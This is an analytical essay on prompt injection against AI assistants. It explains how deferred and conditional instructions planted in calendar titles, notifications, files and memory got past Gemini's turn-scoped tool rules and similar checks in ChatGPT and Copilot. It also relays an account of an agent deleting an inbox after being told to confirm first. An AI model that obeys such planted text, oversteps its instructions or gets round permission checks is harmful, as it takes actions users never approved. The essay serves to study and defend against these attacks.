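Each rating combines impact and likelihood. Impact has four dimensions (financial, operational, safety and privacy), and only the highest one counts toward the rating. The opened window counts as critical because of its effect on privacy.

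Likelihood is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. By the study's criteria, the window attack gets 3 for needing only ordinary equipment, 2 for needing the computing skills of a graduate, 3 for being possible at any time, 2 for requiring the user's email address, 3 for taking less than a day to prepare and 2 for depending on a routine action by the user. The average is

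(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5.

Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". A very likely attack with a critical impact is a critical risk.

All the scenarios except phishing have this likelihood. Phishing scores 0 for user interaction because the user also has to enter confidential details, and its average of about 2.2 makes it "likely".

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their own list gives 71%, or 10 of 14 scenarios (four critical, two very high and four high). They do not show how they calculated 73%. It could be 11 of the 15 rows in their summary table, which lists video streaming twice, once for an invitation and once for an email. It could also be the share among the 11 scenarios for which they describe an experiment, 8 of which are rated high to critical.

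The difference between 71% and 73% is unimportant, and lowering the likelihood of the attacks by one level would not change the share either. A deferred attack arguably deserves 1 for user interaction instead of 2, because it needs two actions from the user, a question and then another message. The average would then fall to 2.3, and the attacks would become "likely" instead of "very likely". Several ratings would drop by a step, but the same 10 scenarios would still be rated high or above. If the attacks were only "moderately likely", the number would fall to six.

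A more serious problem is that "likelihood" does not include how often the model follows the instruction once it has read it. Five of the six scores describe what the attacker needs, and the sixth describes what the user has to do. An attack that worked once in a hundred attempts would get the same score as one that worked every time.

The memory attack shows how much depends on this choice. Google considered it unlikely, but Nassi and colleagues call it very likely because it takes as little effort to attempt as the others. They agree with Google that the risk is low, but only because their summary table rates the impact of disinformation as negligible. Their text calls the effect on the user's safety minor, which would make the risk medium under their own matrix. They consider only disinformation in this class, although they note that an attacker could store a standing instruction, such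 as one to keep recommending an investment.

Nassi and colleagues repeat the assessment with their proposed defences in place. They rate six scenarios as medium risk, four as low and four as very low, based on a forecast of how hard the defences would be to bypass.

### What a demonstration on the researchers' own accounts can establish

Nassi and colleagues ran every experiment on their own Gemini accounts so that nobody else would be affected, and shared video recordings of the results with Google. This was the responsible way to test a product in use, but it limits the conclusions that can be drawn.

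The study reports no success rates, so readers cannot tell how many attempts each recording took, or how often the same invitation would work on another account, with a different conversation history or a different version of the model. Gemini at the time ran on models such as 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced several times. The researchers also acted as the user. They knew what was in the invitation, and they continued the conversation in a way that let the attack proceed. Finding out whether ordinary users would do the same, or would notice something odd in the assistant's answer, would require a study with other participants.

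Because of these limits, the recordings are weak evidence for the 73% risk estimate, but they are still good evidence that the rule has a gap. Estimating how many people an attack would harm requires a rate. A single success, such as a window opening one turn later, is enough to show that a fixed restriction has a gap, provided the restriction was in force at the time.

In its published response, Google calls the techniques and scenarios "theoretical", although recordings show the attacks working on its own product. The company nevertheless treated the report as urgent. It asked for 90 days to develop defences, brought forward work that was already under way and reran the researchers' prompts with numerous variations. Besides the broader confirmations, Google lists stricter handling of links and better detection of malicious instructions. A confirmation can stop a deferred call if the software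 asks for it in the turn when the call comes. Google does not mention any change to how long a restriction lasts after the assistant has read untrusted content.

### The entry in MITRE's catalogue

Two years after Rehberger's first report, deferral received a standard name. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, added "Delay Execution of LLM Instructions" (AML.T0094) to *ATLAS* (2020) on 4 November 2025. *ATLAS* is MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which security teams use to plan tests and compare defences.

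The MITRE entry covers instructions that an AI system is to follow in response to a future event, such as a keyword or the next interaction. It lists the technique under "Defense Evasion" because the delay is meant to avoid detection or get around a control. The entry describes turn-scoped rules, which some AI agents use to block certain tools or data sources during a turn that has untrusted data in context. An attacker can bypass these rules by delaying the instruction. The entry does not name a vendor, so MITRE treats the gap as a weakness of this type of defence rather than of a particular product.

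ATLAS rates the technique's maturity as "Demonstrated". One ATLAS case study, whose steps match the invitation attacks on Gemini, lists the technique at the step where the instruction delays the action to avoid the restrictions of the original turn. The user's later reply, which triggers the action, is a separate step under a different technique.

The catalogue also contains 37 mitigations, but its July 2026 release links none of them to AML.T0094. D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, lists no countermeasures for the technique either, because nobody has yet defined the connections from which D3FEND derives them. Its page for the technique, MITRE's *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions*, has only the definition and an invitation to contribute.

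Despite the missing links, ATLAS includes a relevant mitigation. "Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data" recommends blocking automatic tool calls or asking the user for confirmation once untrusted data has entered the model's context. For actions with serious consequences, it suggests considering confirmation in every case. MITRE links this mitigation to three other techniques: the misuse of an agent's tools, the theft of data through them and the destruction of data. The advice applies to the context and is not limited to one turn, so a vendor that followed it literally would keep the restriction in place for as long as the stranger's title remained in the context. The call to open the window in the second turn would then fail or wait for the user's approval.

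## Conditional instructions: when a user's ordinary reply is taken as permission

A restriction that lasts as long as the stranger's title is in the context cannot be avoided by delaying the action. But if the user can lift it by approving an action, the software needs a reliable way to recognise approval. This is difficult because approval can be a single word, such as "yes", which people also say to an assistant for many other reasons.

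### What a condition adds to a delay

A turn-scoped rule misses an instruction to act in the next turn whatever happens, which has a delay and almost no condition. The rule does stop an instruction to act if today's calendar contains a certain meeting. That instruction has a condition but needs no delay, because the assistant can check the calendar in the same turn that it reads the instruction.

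A condition tied to the user's reply always delays the tool call, since a reply starts a new turn. It also places the call directly after something the user said, so the call looks like the assistant's response to a request. In the 2025 demonstrations, the user's message only continued the conversation and had nothing to do with windows. Software that checked only for a recent user message would have allowed the call, but comparing the message with the call could have revealed the mismatch.

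### When a "yes" is consent

Suppose the assistant asks whether to open the bedroom window and the user replies "yes". The reply is consent to that call only if it meets four requirements, and each can fail in an ordinary conversation:

| Requirement | Example of failure | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user took in the question | The question follows a long answer, and the user stopped reading after the first line | No, though it can make the question harder to miss |
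| The question named the action and its target | The assistant offers to "get the house ready", and the user expects it to turn on the lights | Yes, by comparing the question with the tool call |
| The reply was an answer to that question | The microphone is on, and the user says "yes" to someone else in the room | Partly, from the timing and the speaker's voice |
| Nothing else could have prompted the reply | The assistant has also asked whether to move a meeting | Yes, if the software allows only one open question at a time |

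A user who types "open the bedroom window" avoids most of these problems by stating both the action and the target. A "yes" gets its meaning from the question, so whoever controls the question decides what the "yes" authorises. When an assistant has untrusted content in its context, a stranger may control the question.

### How browsers dealt with borrowed clicks

Web browsers had a similar problem with pop-up windows. Pages opened them unasked, so browser makers began to allow a pop-up only right after the user clicked or pressed a key. The HTML standard calls this "user activation". Its short-lived form expires within a few seconds, and some operations use it up, so one click cannot open a series of windows. User activation shows that a person has just done something on the page, but not what the person wanted, so a page can still open an advertisement when the user clicks to play a video.

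Clickjacking, which security researchers Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman named in 2008, misuses the user's consent more directly. A malicious page gets the user to click another site's button while they think they are clicking something else. The other site receives a genuine click from a logged-in user and cannot detect the deception from the click itself.

Browser makers responded by letting a site forbid other pages from embedding it, which gave the site back control over what users see around its buttons. An assistant that asks for permission in the conversation has no comparable protection, because its questions appear in the same text as its answers, and a stranger's instruction can influence both.

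### A test of Google's repair

Google's repair after the invitation study seems to have taken the user's words into account. One of that study's three authors, Or Yair, tested the repair on Gemini's voice assistant, using phone notifications as the untrusted content. Any app that can send the phone a message can supply this content, and SafeBreach notes that people often ask to hear their notifications. When Gemini asks a question, it turns on the microphone and waits, which makes the user much more likely to reply.

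The earlier deferred technique failed in every attempt, but the window opened when Gemini plainly asked whether to open it and the user agreed. Yair inferred that the new check evaluated the user's last message together with the assistant's last output to determine whether the reply made sense as permission. Yair then found a way to make the check treat the reply as an answer to a different question from the one the user understood, so a user who agreed to something harmless also authorised opening the window.

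If Yair's inference is right, the software allowed the call when it treated the user's affirmative reply as the answer to a question about that call. The user consented only if they also understood the question to be about that call. The check is therefore safe only when the user is answering the same question the software takes them to be answering, and it had no way to confirm this.

Google's new check was better than a turn-scoped rule because a reply on an unrelated subject no longer allowed the call. But it used the assistant's last output to determine what the user had been asked, and the stranger's text could influence that output. Rehberger's memory attack had already shown how outside text can end up in words the software attributes to the assistant.

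With this technique, Yair could again control household devices, open web addresses and stream video from the user's phone. The technique also reached two functions that the team's earlier attacks had not. SafeBreach reports that deferred instructions had worked on every tool except those with long-term effects, for which Google seemed to have a stricter check. Rehberger, however, had saved false memories with a deferred instruction in late 2024. Google may have tightened the check in between, or the versions of Gemini may have differed.

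Simulated consent also got past this stricter check. In one demonstration, The Hacker News (2026) reports, Gemini permanently saved a false name for the user. Gemini's memory is tied to the user's account, so an entry made through a phone can also affect Gemini on a computer or a smart speaker. In another demonstration, Gemini scheduled a daily task to read the user's recent messages.

SafeBreach published videos of these attacks but no success rates. The videos show that the check could be bypassed, but not how often the attacks would succeed. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the technique outside their tests, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*.

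Yair reported the attacks on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that its improved content classifier had stopped them. But detecting malicious text doesn't establish what the user agreed to, and Google has not said whether it also changed the check on the user's reply. If it didn't, an injection that the classifier misses would face the same check as before.

At least one Google engineer has doubts about relying on such filters. *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), ai-era's machine-written summary of a talk by Nicolas Lidzborski of Google Workspace, reports that he called reactive filtering a losing game of cat and mouse and argued for layered structural defences.

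### The forecast of experts, processors and months

Nassi and colleagues forecast what an attacker would need to get past their full set of defences, and Yair's bypass partly tests that forecast. In the table, a higher score again means an easier attack. The last column is a rough estimate that applies Nassi and colleagues' criteria to SafeBreach's account.

| Factor | Window attack, early 2025 | Forecast with the full set of defences | Yair's bypass |
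|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 (a cluster of processors) | 3 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 (doctoral-level skills in AI) | 2 |
| Opportunity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge needed | 2 | 0 (how the defences work internally) | 2 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 (months) | 0 |
| User interaction | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 | 2.0 |
| Likelihood | Very likely | Unlikely | Likely |

The forecast may have been right about the time, since Paganini (2026) writes in *Fake Context Alignment* that Yair spent months trying to break the patched assistant. But Yair mentions no cluster of processors, and worked out the check's probable behaviour by trial and error, without access to Google's code. The study rates the impact of an opened window as critical, which would have made it a medium risk under the forecast but makes it a very high risk with the estimated scores.

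Only the first attacker needs months to prepare. Someone who already knows the technique could prepare an attack in less than a day, which would raise the time score to 3 and the average to 2.5, the same as before Google's repairs.

This is still not a fair test of the forecast, because nobody outside Google knows whether the full set of defenses was in place. SafeBreach reports that Google had blocked chains of tools, but neither company mentions the proposed comparison of what the assistant would do with and without the outside content. Yair also used notifications, which the 2025 study did not examine.

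Even the full set might have been vulnerable to the same bypass. Three of its five defences can end with the assistant asking the user a question: the limit on chains, the comparison and one form of the control on external data. If the assistant asks in the conversation, an attacker who can simulate consent gets past all three. The stricter form of the control, a ban on starting other agents after reading outside content, would have stopped Yair's attack if the ban lasted beyond the turn in which the assistant read the content.

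### When a document's title may pass for intent

Simulated consent still needs a reply from the user. Johann Rehberger has suggested that software may also find signs of the user's intent in text the user never wrote. *Your Agent Works For Me Now* (Rehberger, 2026), a conference talk from March, presented further attacks on Gemini and other assistants. Its abstract (Thinkst, 2026) mentions "intent activation tricks that bypass existing mitigations".

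ai-era's *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), a machine-written summary of the transcript, describes one of the demonstrations. Gemini processed a document whose title resembled a request to the home agent, and a speaker in the house then played a message that Rehberger had chosen. Rehberger's hypothesis was that the title had entered the context and that the check which makes the tool available had read it as the user's intent. The summary describes the result as a bypass of the fixes Google made after the invitation study.

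Rehberger had no access to Gemini's code, and the title could have produced the same result just by influencing the model. Repeating the test with a neutral title would show whether the title mattered, but not whether it affected the check or the model. A log of which tools the software offered the model would help more. The summary is also an imperfect guide to the talk, because it presents delayed tool invocation as a new finding when Rehberger had published the technique two years earlier.

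According to ai-era's *Delayed Tool Invocation*, when the user's own request concerned email or the calendar, Gemini's Workspace tool was available for the session, and an injection could use it even in the turn in which it arrived. If this is correct, Gemini's original block depended partly on whether the user had shown an interest in the subject. Someone who asks about today's meetings has a reason to use Workspace but has not asked the assistant to open a particular document, so inferring intent from the topic allows much more than the user agreed to.

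According to the summaries, conditional attacks also caused Microsoft's Copilot to save false memories, a problem Microsoft has since fixed, and caused ChatGPT to change a personalisation setting after the user's next reply. Rehberger noted that ChatGPT did not appear to have a block like Gemini's. OpenAI classified the report as a guardrail issue rather than a security vulnerability.

Rehberger nevertheless told the audience that Google's practice of withholding tools was a step in the right direction. Rehberger advised developers to assume that an injection can call any tool unless a control prevents it, and to work out what damage each call could do.

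### How much protection a confirmation gives

With a confirmation dialog, the assistant asks the user directly, which avoids guesswork about topics and titles. A user who hears "Do you want to open the bedroom window?" and doesn't want it open will probably say no. Yair's bypass was necessary because an honest question gives the user a chance to refuse.

The software has to enforce the confirmation step, because an instruction to ask first, given in the conversation, is only more text in the model's context. Willison (2026) relays a user's account of telling an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watching it delete an inbox. The user could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

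Even when an assistant is required to ask for permission, the question protects only users who think about it before answering. The best figures on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts.

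That percentage alone is weak evidence of attention, since most of the commands were probably safe. A test with commands known to be dangerous measures attention better. In Anthropic's results, as relayed by the blog Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

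The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, because the testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Many people may find it hard to tell from a line of code what a command will do. If so, clearer prompts would help more than fewer prompts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which Hyrax takes as a sign that they read plans carefully. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure does not measure attention to danger.

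An assistant that rarely asks for permission, and uses plain words to ask about a window, should get better answers than a programming tool that asks about commands every few minutes. But a driver listening to messages has less attention to spare than a programmer at a screen.

Anthropic used its results to justify replacing most of these prompts with automated review. Willison agrees that this is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection than accidental damage. The classifier may miss more than 11% when someone designs an attack to evade it.

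### Making the question harder to forge

The user in Yair's test answered sensibly but had understood a different question, so paying closer attention would not have helped. Messages in the conversation, including approval requests written by the model, are also easy to fake. SafeBreach showed that an injection could make Gemini, without calling another tool, pass on a false message that looked like a system error or attribute invented words to one of the user's contacts.

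One remedy is to request approval in a separate, trusted display where the model's output cannot appear. Ordinary software would write the question from the pending tool call, and the user could approve the call only through a control in that display, so a "yes" in the conversation would not authorise it. Windows does something similar when a program requests administrator rights. By default, it dims the screen and puts the question on a separate desktop that ordinary programs cannot draw on or click.

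Requiring the user to confirm an action by tapping a button on a screen is inconvenient, particularly with a voice assistant, because a driver cannot safely do it. The vendor could have software speak a fixed question and accept only the next answer, but the user would still have to tell that question apart from the assistant's other speech. Alternatively, the vendor could disable sensitive voice actions after the assistant has read outside text. SafeBreach advises vendors to track every channel between the assistant and the user, since output the user does not notice can still change the context.

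The question should also contain the exact arguments of the call, such as "open" and "bedroom window", and the approval should be valid for that call only. European payment rules apply this principle to online purchases, where the code that authorises a payment is tied to one amount and one payee and stops working if either changes. An assistant that followed this principle could not treat approval for the lights as approval to open a window.

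Showing the user an action's exact arguments helps only when they make clear what the action will do. In Yair's video demonstration, Google's software checked the reputation of a web address but not where the address led. The address passed, and the phone joined a video call. A dialog displaying the same address would not have warned the user that the camera would be used. For such a link, the software would have to resolve the final destination, then ask the user to approve the call.

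When the question fails, the user may still be able to stop or reverse the action. Nassi and colleagues propose a countdown with a cancel button before some operations, a notice after each operation, and a button to undo it. They left the countdown out of their risk estimates because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack, and they recommend it only as a last resort.

An undo button works well for a deleted calendar event, and reasonably well for a false memory if the user finds it before it has influenced much else. It can close a window that was opened, but it can't remove an intruder who has already entered. A vendor can delay sending an email for a short time, but once a stranger has received the message or watched the video, the user can't reverse that.

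## What a rule must remember: cases from other products and the theory of enforceable policies

The evidence for the turn-scoped gap comes from Gemini, so the gap could be one company's mistake. In 2025, researchers also got past restrictions in ChatGPT and Copilot. Those restrictions failed for partly different reasons, so comparing the cases helps separate the effects of a rule's short record from other weaknesses of fixed rules.

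### ChatGPT: a rule that held in one order

ChatGPT can read a user's Gmail, Google Drive and other accounts through a feature called Connectors, and it can save facts about the user in its long-term store, Memory. To keep instructions in connected accounts from reaching Memory, OpenAI barred ChatGPT from using Memory in a chat where it had used Connectors, according to *ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware, which tested the restriction.

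The rule lasted for the whole chat, so an attacker could not have got past it by waiting a turn. But it applied in only one order, so ChatGPT could still read Memory first and then use Connectors. ChatGPT could also change Memory by following instructions in a file the user had shared, apparently because the rule did not count a shared file as a Connector.

Radware used both gaps. An outside file put instructions into Memory. In later chats, ChatGPT read them, used a Connector to collect further instructions from the user's email, and carried those out before answering the user. Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

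Deferral is only part of this attack. The rule's failure to block Memory followed by a Connector is a separate blind spot, since an instruction that used them in that order in a single turn would also have got through. The saved instructions were deferred and conditional. They took effect whenever the user wrote, in chats where nobody had shared the file.

### Copilot: a check on the first request

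Microsoft's Copilot had a safeguard that could remove personal data from a web request before the assistant sent it. *Reprompt* (2026), from the data-security company Varonis, reports that the safeguard checked only the first request. Varonis thinks Microsoft probably limited it for performance reasons.

This blind spot concerns repetition. Copilot made the later requests without waiting for another message from the user, so the instruction was immediate (*k* = 0 in the earlier notation). A longer record was also unnecessary, because software can apply the same check to every request without storing anything about previous ones. Varonis advises vendors to keep safeguards active during repeated actions and follow-up requests.

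The attack also put a stranger's text in the user's message. It began with a link that filled in the message when the user clicked it. A rule that checks for untrusted content only in emails, files and web pages would have recorded *u* = 0 for that message.

According to Red Hot Cyber, Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft released the fix on 13 January 2026. Windows Central (2026) gives the same date for the fix, and Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) appeared the next day. The 26 January date on Varonis's page is when the page was last updated. The flaw affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, but not Microsoft 365 Copilot.

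### What a monitor can enforce

Neither company has published how its check worked, but both checks behaved like execution monitors, which watch a program's steps and intervene before a forbidden one. The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the limits of such monitors in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). Schneider's monitor observes a single run of a program and can halt it, but has no information about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

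Let *p*(*σ*) mean that the run *σ* is acceptable. A policy that such a monitor can enforce has to meet three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself. A program complies if *p*(*σ*) holds for every run *σ* it can produce.
- If *p* fails for a partial run, it fails for every continuation of that run. The monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
- If *p* fails for a run, it already fails after some finite number of steps. Otherwise there would be no moment at which to intervene.

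Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. Each one rules out a specific bad event, such as opening a file without permission. A promise that every request will eventually get an answer is not a safety property, because an unanswered request could always be answered later.

One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A monitor enforcing this policy needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it. For an assistant, reading untrusted content corresponds to reading a file, and making any sensitive tool call corresponds to sending a message. Under the turn-scoped rule that Rehberger inferred, the monitor has the same two states but returns to the first whenever the user sends a message.

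The deferred instruction gets through because of that transition. A rule without it still meets Schneider's conditions and needs to store only one bit, so a vendor could keep the record longer without meeting a theoretical obstacle or using more storage.

With an assistant, unlike Schneider's programs, the software usually blocks one call and lets the conversation continue. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a corresponding result for gates that check an agent's actions before they happen. Such a gate can enforce a safety policy if it can recognise every acceptable history, given correct answers to the questions on which the policy depends. Software can reliably answer some of these questions, such as whether the user has revoked access. Others, such as whether an email contains personal information, require a judgement that may be wrong. Developers already write policies in this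 form. In *Trident* (2026), a policy for an agent is a set of states with transitions between them, and each transition specifies a tool and the condition for using it.

Schneider also warned that the policy on files works only if its designers have found every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Designers must also find every way text can come in. OpenAI's rule covered Connectors, but a shared file could also change Memory.

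### Code that has already returned

More than twenty years ago, Java and Microsoft's .NET, two widely used platforms for running programs, had a gap much like Gemini's. Both ran code from sources they trusted to different degrees and relied on a check called stack inspection. The call stack lists the functions that have started but not yet finished. Before a sensitive operation, the system checked that every function on the list had permission for it.

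*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) describes an attack that this check misses. A trusted program, A, calls an untrusted plug-in, B, to get the name of a temporary file, but B returns the name of a password file instead. A then calls C, a library function, to delete the file. By this time B has finished and left the stack. All the code still on the stack has permission to delete files, so the system deletes the password file.

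The stack is only a fragment of the whole execution, as *History-Based Access Control with Local Policies* (2005) points out. Abadi and Fournet proposed to base permissions on the history instead. Each piece of code has a fixed set of static rights, *S*. The system also keeps a set of current rights, *R*, and narrows it each time a piece of code runs:

*R* after the step = *R* before the step ∩ *S* of the code that runs.

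B has no right to delete files, so *R* loses that right when B runs and does not regain it when B returns. C's attempt to delete the password file then fails.

The steps correspond closely to the two turns of the window attack:

| In the program | In the assistant |
|---|---|
| A calls the plug-in B | In turn 1, the orchestrator asks the calendar agent for events |
| B returns a file name that A did not expect | The stranger's title enters the orchestrator's context |
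| B leaves the stack | The user's next message resets the rule's record |
| A calls C to delete the file | In turn 2, the orchestrator calls the home agent to open the window |
| Stack inspection finds only trusted code and allows the deletion | The turn-scoped rule finds no untrusted content in turn 2 and allows the call |
| With history-based rights, the right to delete is gone | With a longer record, the call fails or waits for approval |

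The comparison is weaker in one respect. A's programmer could in principle check the file name before using it, although Abadi and Fournet thought this impractical for libraries written without such attacks in mind. An orchestrator's developer has no equivalent check, because nobody can list every sentence that a language model might treat as an instruction.

In Abadi and Fournet's model, code can regain rights only through an explicit step. One such step, called "Accept", lets trusted code run something untrusted, check the result and then restore the rights it lost. A user's confirmation in an assistant works similarly, but for a single action. Both protections fail without a real check, as when a programmer restores rights without looking at the result or a user approves a question they have misunderstood.

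Abadi and Fournet expected older programs to run into more refusals under their scheme. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann later objected that history-based control, though safe, may stop authorised code from running. For instance, C's deletion would have failed even if B had returned a harmless file name. The scheme records which code ran but not which data it affected, so Abadi and Fournet call it a "pragmatic approximation" to controls that follow the data.

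History-based policies are also safety properties, as Basin et al. (2012) note, so they fall within the class that Schneider's monitors can enforce.

In another of Abadi and Fournet's examples, a program may use code from either of two competing companies, but once it has used one company's code, it may not use the other's. OpenAI's rule barred Memory after Connectors but not Connectors after Memory. If ChatGPT consulted Memory at the start of every chat, barring both orders would have stopped users with Memory switched on from ever using Connectors. This may be why OpenAI left the second order open, though the company has not said so.

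### The longer rule

For an assistant, the simplest history-based rule covers the whole session. Let *h*(*t*) = 1 if the assistant has read untrusted content in turn *t* or any earlier turn of the session, and 0 otherwise. When *h*(*t*) = 1, the software denies a sensitive tool call or asks the user to approve it.

In the window attack, *h* is still 1 in the second turn, so the call to open the window fails or waits for the user's answer. The result is the same no matter how many turns pass or which event triggers the instruction, as long as the session continues.

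As long as the whole conversation stays in the context, *h* equals *c*, the earlier variable for untrusted content in the context. The two can differ once the software shortens a long conversation. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) examines how this shortening affects a user's legitimate restrictions. A policy stated early in the task may drop out of the context that software assembles for the agent to act on, or survive only as a weaker summary.

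A stranger's title can go through the same process. If it drops out completely, the longer rule still restricts calls that the title can no longer influence. If a summary keeps the instruction but not its source, a check that searches the context for text labelled as untrusted will find nothing, while *h* still has the correct value. Software should therefore store *h* outside the context. Schneider likewise required that a program have no way to alter its monitor's state.

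The longer rule makes the assistant much less convenient to use. In the earlier nine-turn conversation, it applies in every turn, not just the first. If the user wants to turn on a light, send an email and move a meeting during the last eight turns, the assistant either refuses three times or asks three questions. Many people are likely to check their mail or calendar early in a session, so refusing would remove much of what they use the assistant for. Asking is more practical, but each extra question adds to approval fatigue.

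### A new session with an old instruction

The longer rule starts again at *h* = 0 when the user opens a new session, but long-term memory does not. Suppose text from a stranger's document has got into memory:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the user does | Asks for a summary of the document | Asks for something unrelated |
| The stranger's text in the context | The document | The memory entry |
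| How the software labels that text | Outside content | A fact about the user |
| *h* | 1 | 0 |
| What the longer rule does with a sensitive call | Denies it or asks | Allows it |

If the vendor lists saving to memory as a sensitive call, the rule can stop the attack in the first session. It fails if the vendor doesn't list saving, if the user approves the entry, or if text reaches memory by a route the rule doesn't cover.

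The record lasts only for a session, so, as with the turn-scoped rule, it expires before the text, which remains until someone deletes it. A later flaw in Copilot was of this kind. According to the United Nations University (UNU), Varonis told Microsoft in December 2025 that a web page could plant directives in Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary. The directives survived sign-outs and device changes. Microsoft released a patch on 18 August 2026.

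A vendor could mark each memory entry that came from outside, but *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) explains how the mark can get lost. An assistant may read several outside texts and save a summary in its own words. A check on authorship finds nothing wrong because the assistant did write the entry, even though the content came from outside. To catch this, the software would have to record what the assistant had read before it wrote each entry.

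The simplest way to do so is to mark everything the assistant saves after reading untrusted content. For someone who often uses the assistant for email, most memory entries could soon be marked. If the assistant loaded them in every session, *h* would be 1 from the first turn, and the user would constantly face questions or refusals.

### The argument that rules cannot solve the problem

The turn-scoped rule fails after one turn, and the longer rule can fail after one session. A sceptic could argue that every other rule will fail somewhere too:

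1. A rule can use only the events that the software records.
2. A wanted action and an unwanted action can leave the same record.
3. Therefore any rule blocks some wanted actions or allows some unwanted ones.

The first premise is true almost by definition. It says nothing, however, about how much the software records, which is the vendor's choice.

The second premise has everyday examples, such as the agent in Díaz and colleagues' account that reads a document and then sends an email. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger version. Its example is an assistant that proposes meeting times and is allowed to reveal when the user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy period is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same period is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are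 free in both runs, so either offer is acceptable by itself, and only comparing the runs shows that the choice varied with the confidential reason.

Each run in this example, taken alone, complies with the policy. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can therefore never raise an alarm. Pandey and colleagues extend the proof to agents that behave partly at random, as language models usually do. For any run that a monitor might observe, they construct a harmless agent and a leaking agent that could each have produced it, so the monitor must either raise a false alarm on the harmless agent or miss the leaking one. Schneider had similarly concluded, for information flow in general, that a monitor of single runs can prevent it only by enforcing a stricter policy that also forbids some acceptable runs.

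Nine language models that Pandey and colleagues used as judges had the same difficulty. When they judged the steps of one run at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked a step in three. When they saw both runs together, eight flagged the problem in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17.

The conclusion does follow when wanted and unwanted actions have identical records. Even then, a rule has a third option: it can have the software ask the user. A reliable answer provides information that the record lacked.

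The conclusion applies to classifiers as well as fixed rules. Ray shows that for any given information, each rate of missed violations has a lowest achievable rate of wrongly blocked actions. No rule, classifier or combination of them that uses only that information can do better. If a trained detector beats a rule that is optimal for its information, the detector must be using information that the rule does not, such as the wording of an email.

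This trade-off can be unfavourable. In Ray's experiments, one gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 test episodes, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. The gate was a small language model, so these figures do not measure how much a fixed rule would disrupt the agent's work.

Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In 389 paired runs, the gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with it. A vendor therefore cannot determine a rule's effect just by applying it to recordings of an agent that ran without it.

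### Can a richer record tell the actions apart?

Premise 2 is ambiguous. It could mean that each record fails to distinguish some pair of actions, or that there is one pair of actions that no possible record can distinguish. The first claim does not imply the second. The argument needs the second claim to show that no rule can work, but most of the examples support only the first.

Suppose the assistant makes 100 calls to household devices after reading untrusted content. In 95 cases, the user's own message named the device and the action. In the other five it did not, and one of those calls came from an injection. The longer rule records the same information for all 100 calls, so it has to block or ask about every call to stop the injection. If the software also records whether the user's message named the action, it can allow the 95 calls and ask only about the other five.

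These figures are invented, but Ray's theorem establishes the general result that additional information never worsens the best achievable tradeoff between missed and wrongly blocked actions. It can improve the tradeoff when it helps distinguish actions that should be blocked from those that should be allowed. The gain here depends on the message actually coming from the user, whereas in the Copilot attack a link had filled it in.

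Ray also tested how much it helps a judge to know the source of an instruction. In each of 123 pairs of cases, the action and the wording of the instruction were identical, but one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output. A judge that isn't told the source can only guess, which gives a score of 0.5. When told the source, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.97, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.56, and a half-billion-parameter model stayed at 0.5, so the smaller models made little or no use of it. A fixed rule that checked the source label would have separated all the pairs, provided the labels were correct.

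Sometimes a rule must allow a command once and deny the same command later. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming agent that uploads a status report to an outside website, then copies a confidential inventory into the report and tries to upload it again. A rule that checks only the command must treat both uploads alike. Software that marks the inventory as sensitive, and passes the mark to every copy, can allow the first upload and deny the second. In tests on two sets of programming tasks, this method blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly flagged 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. Attacks that broke no rule about the flow of data were outside the scope.

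Software can follow a copied file because it can observe which data went where. It can't trace data through a language model this way, because the model produces each output from its whole context. Sistla and colleagues therefore give the agent's context a single label. Once the agent has read something sensitive, the software also marks whatever the agent then writes from that context. *APPA* (2026) similarly lets each new input preserve or narrow an agent's permissions but never widen them, much as Abadi and Fournet's current rights cannot grow without an explicit step.

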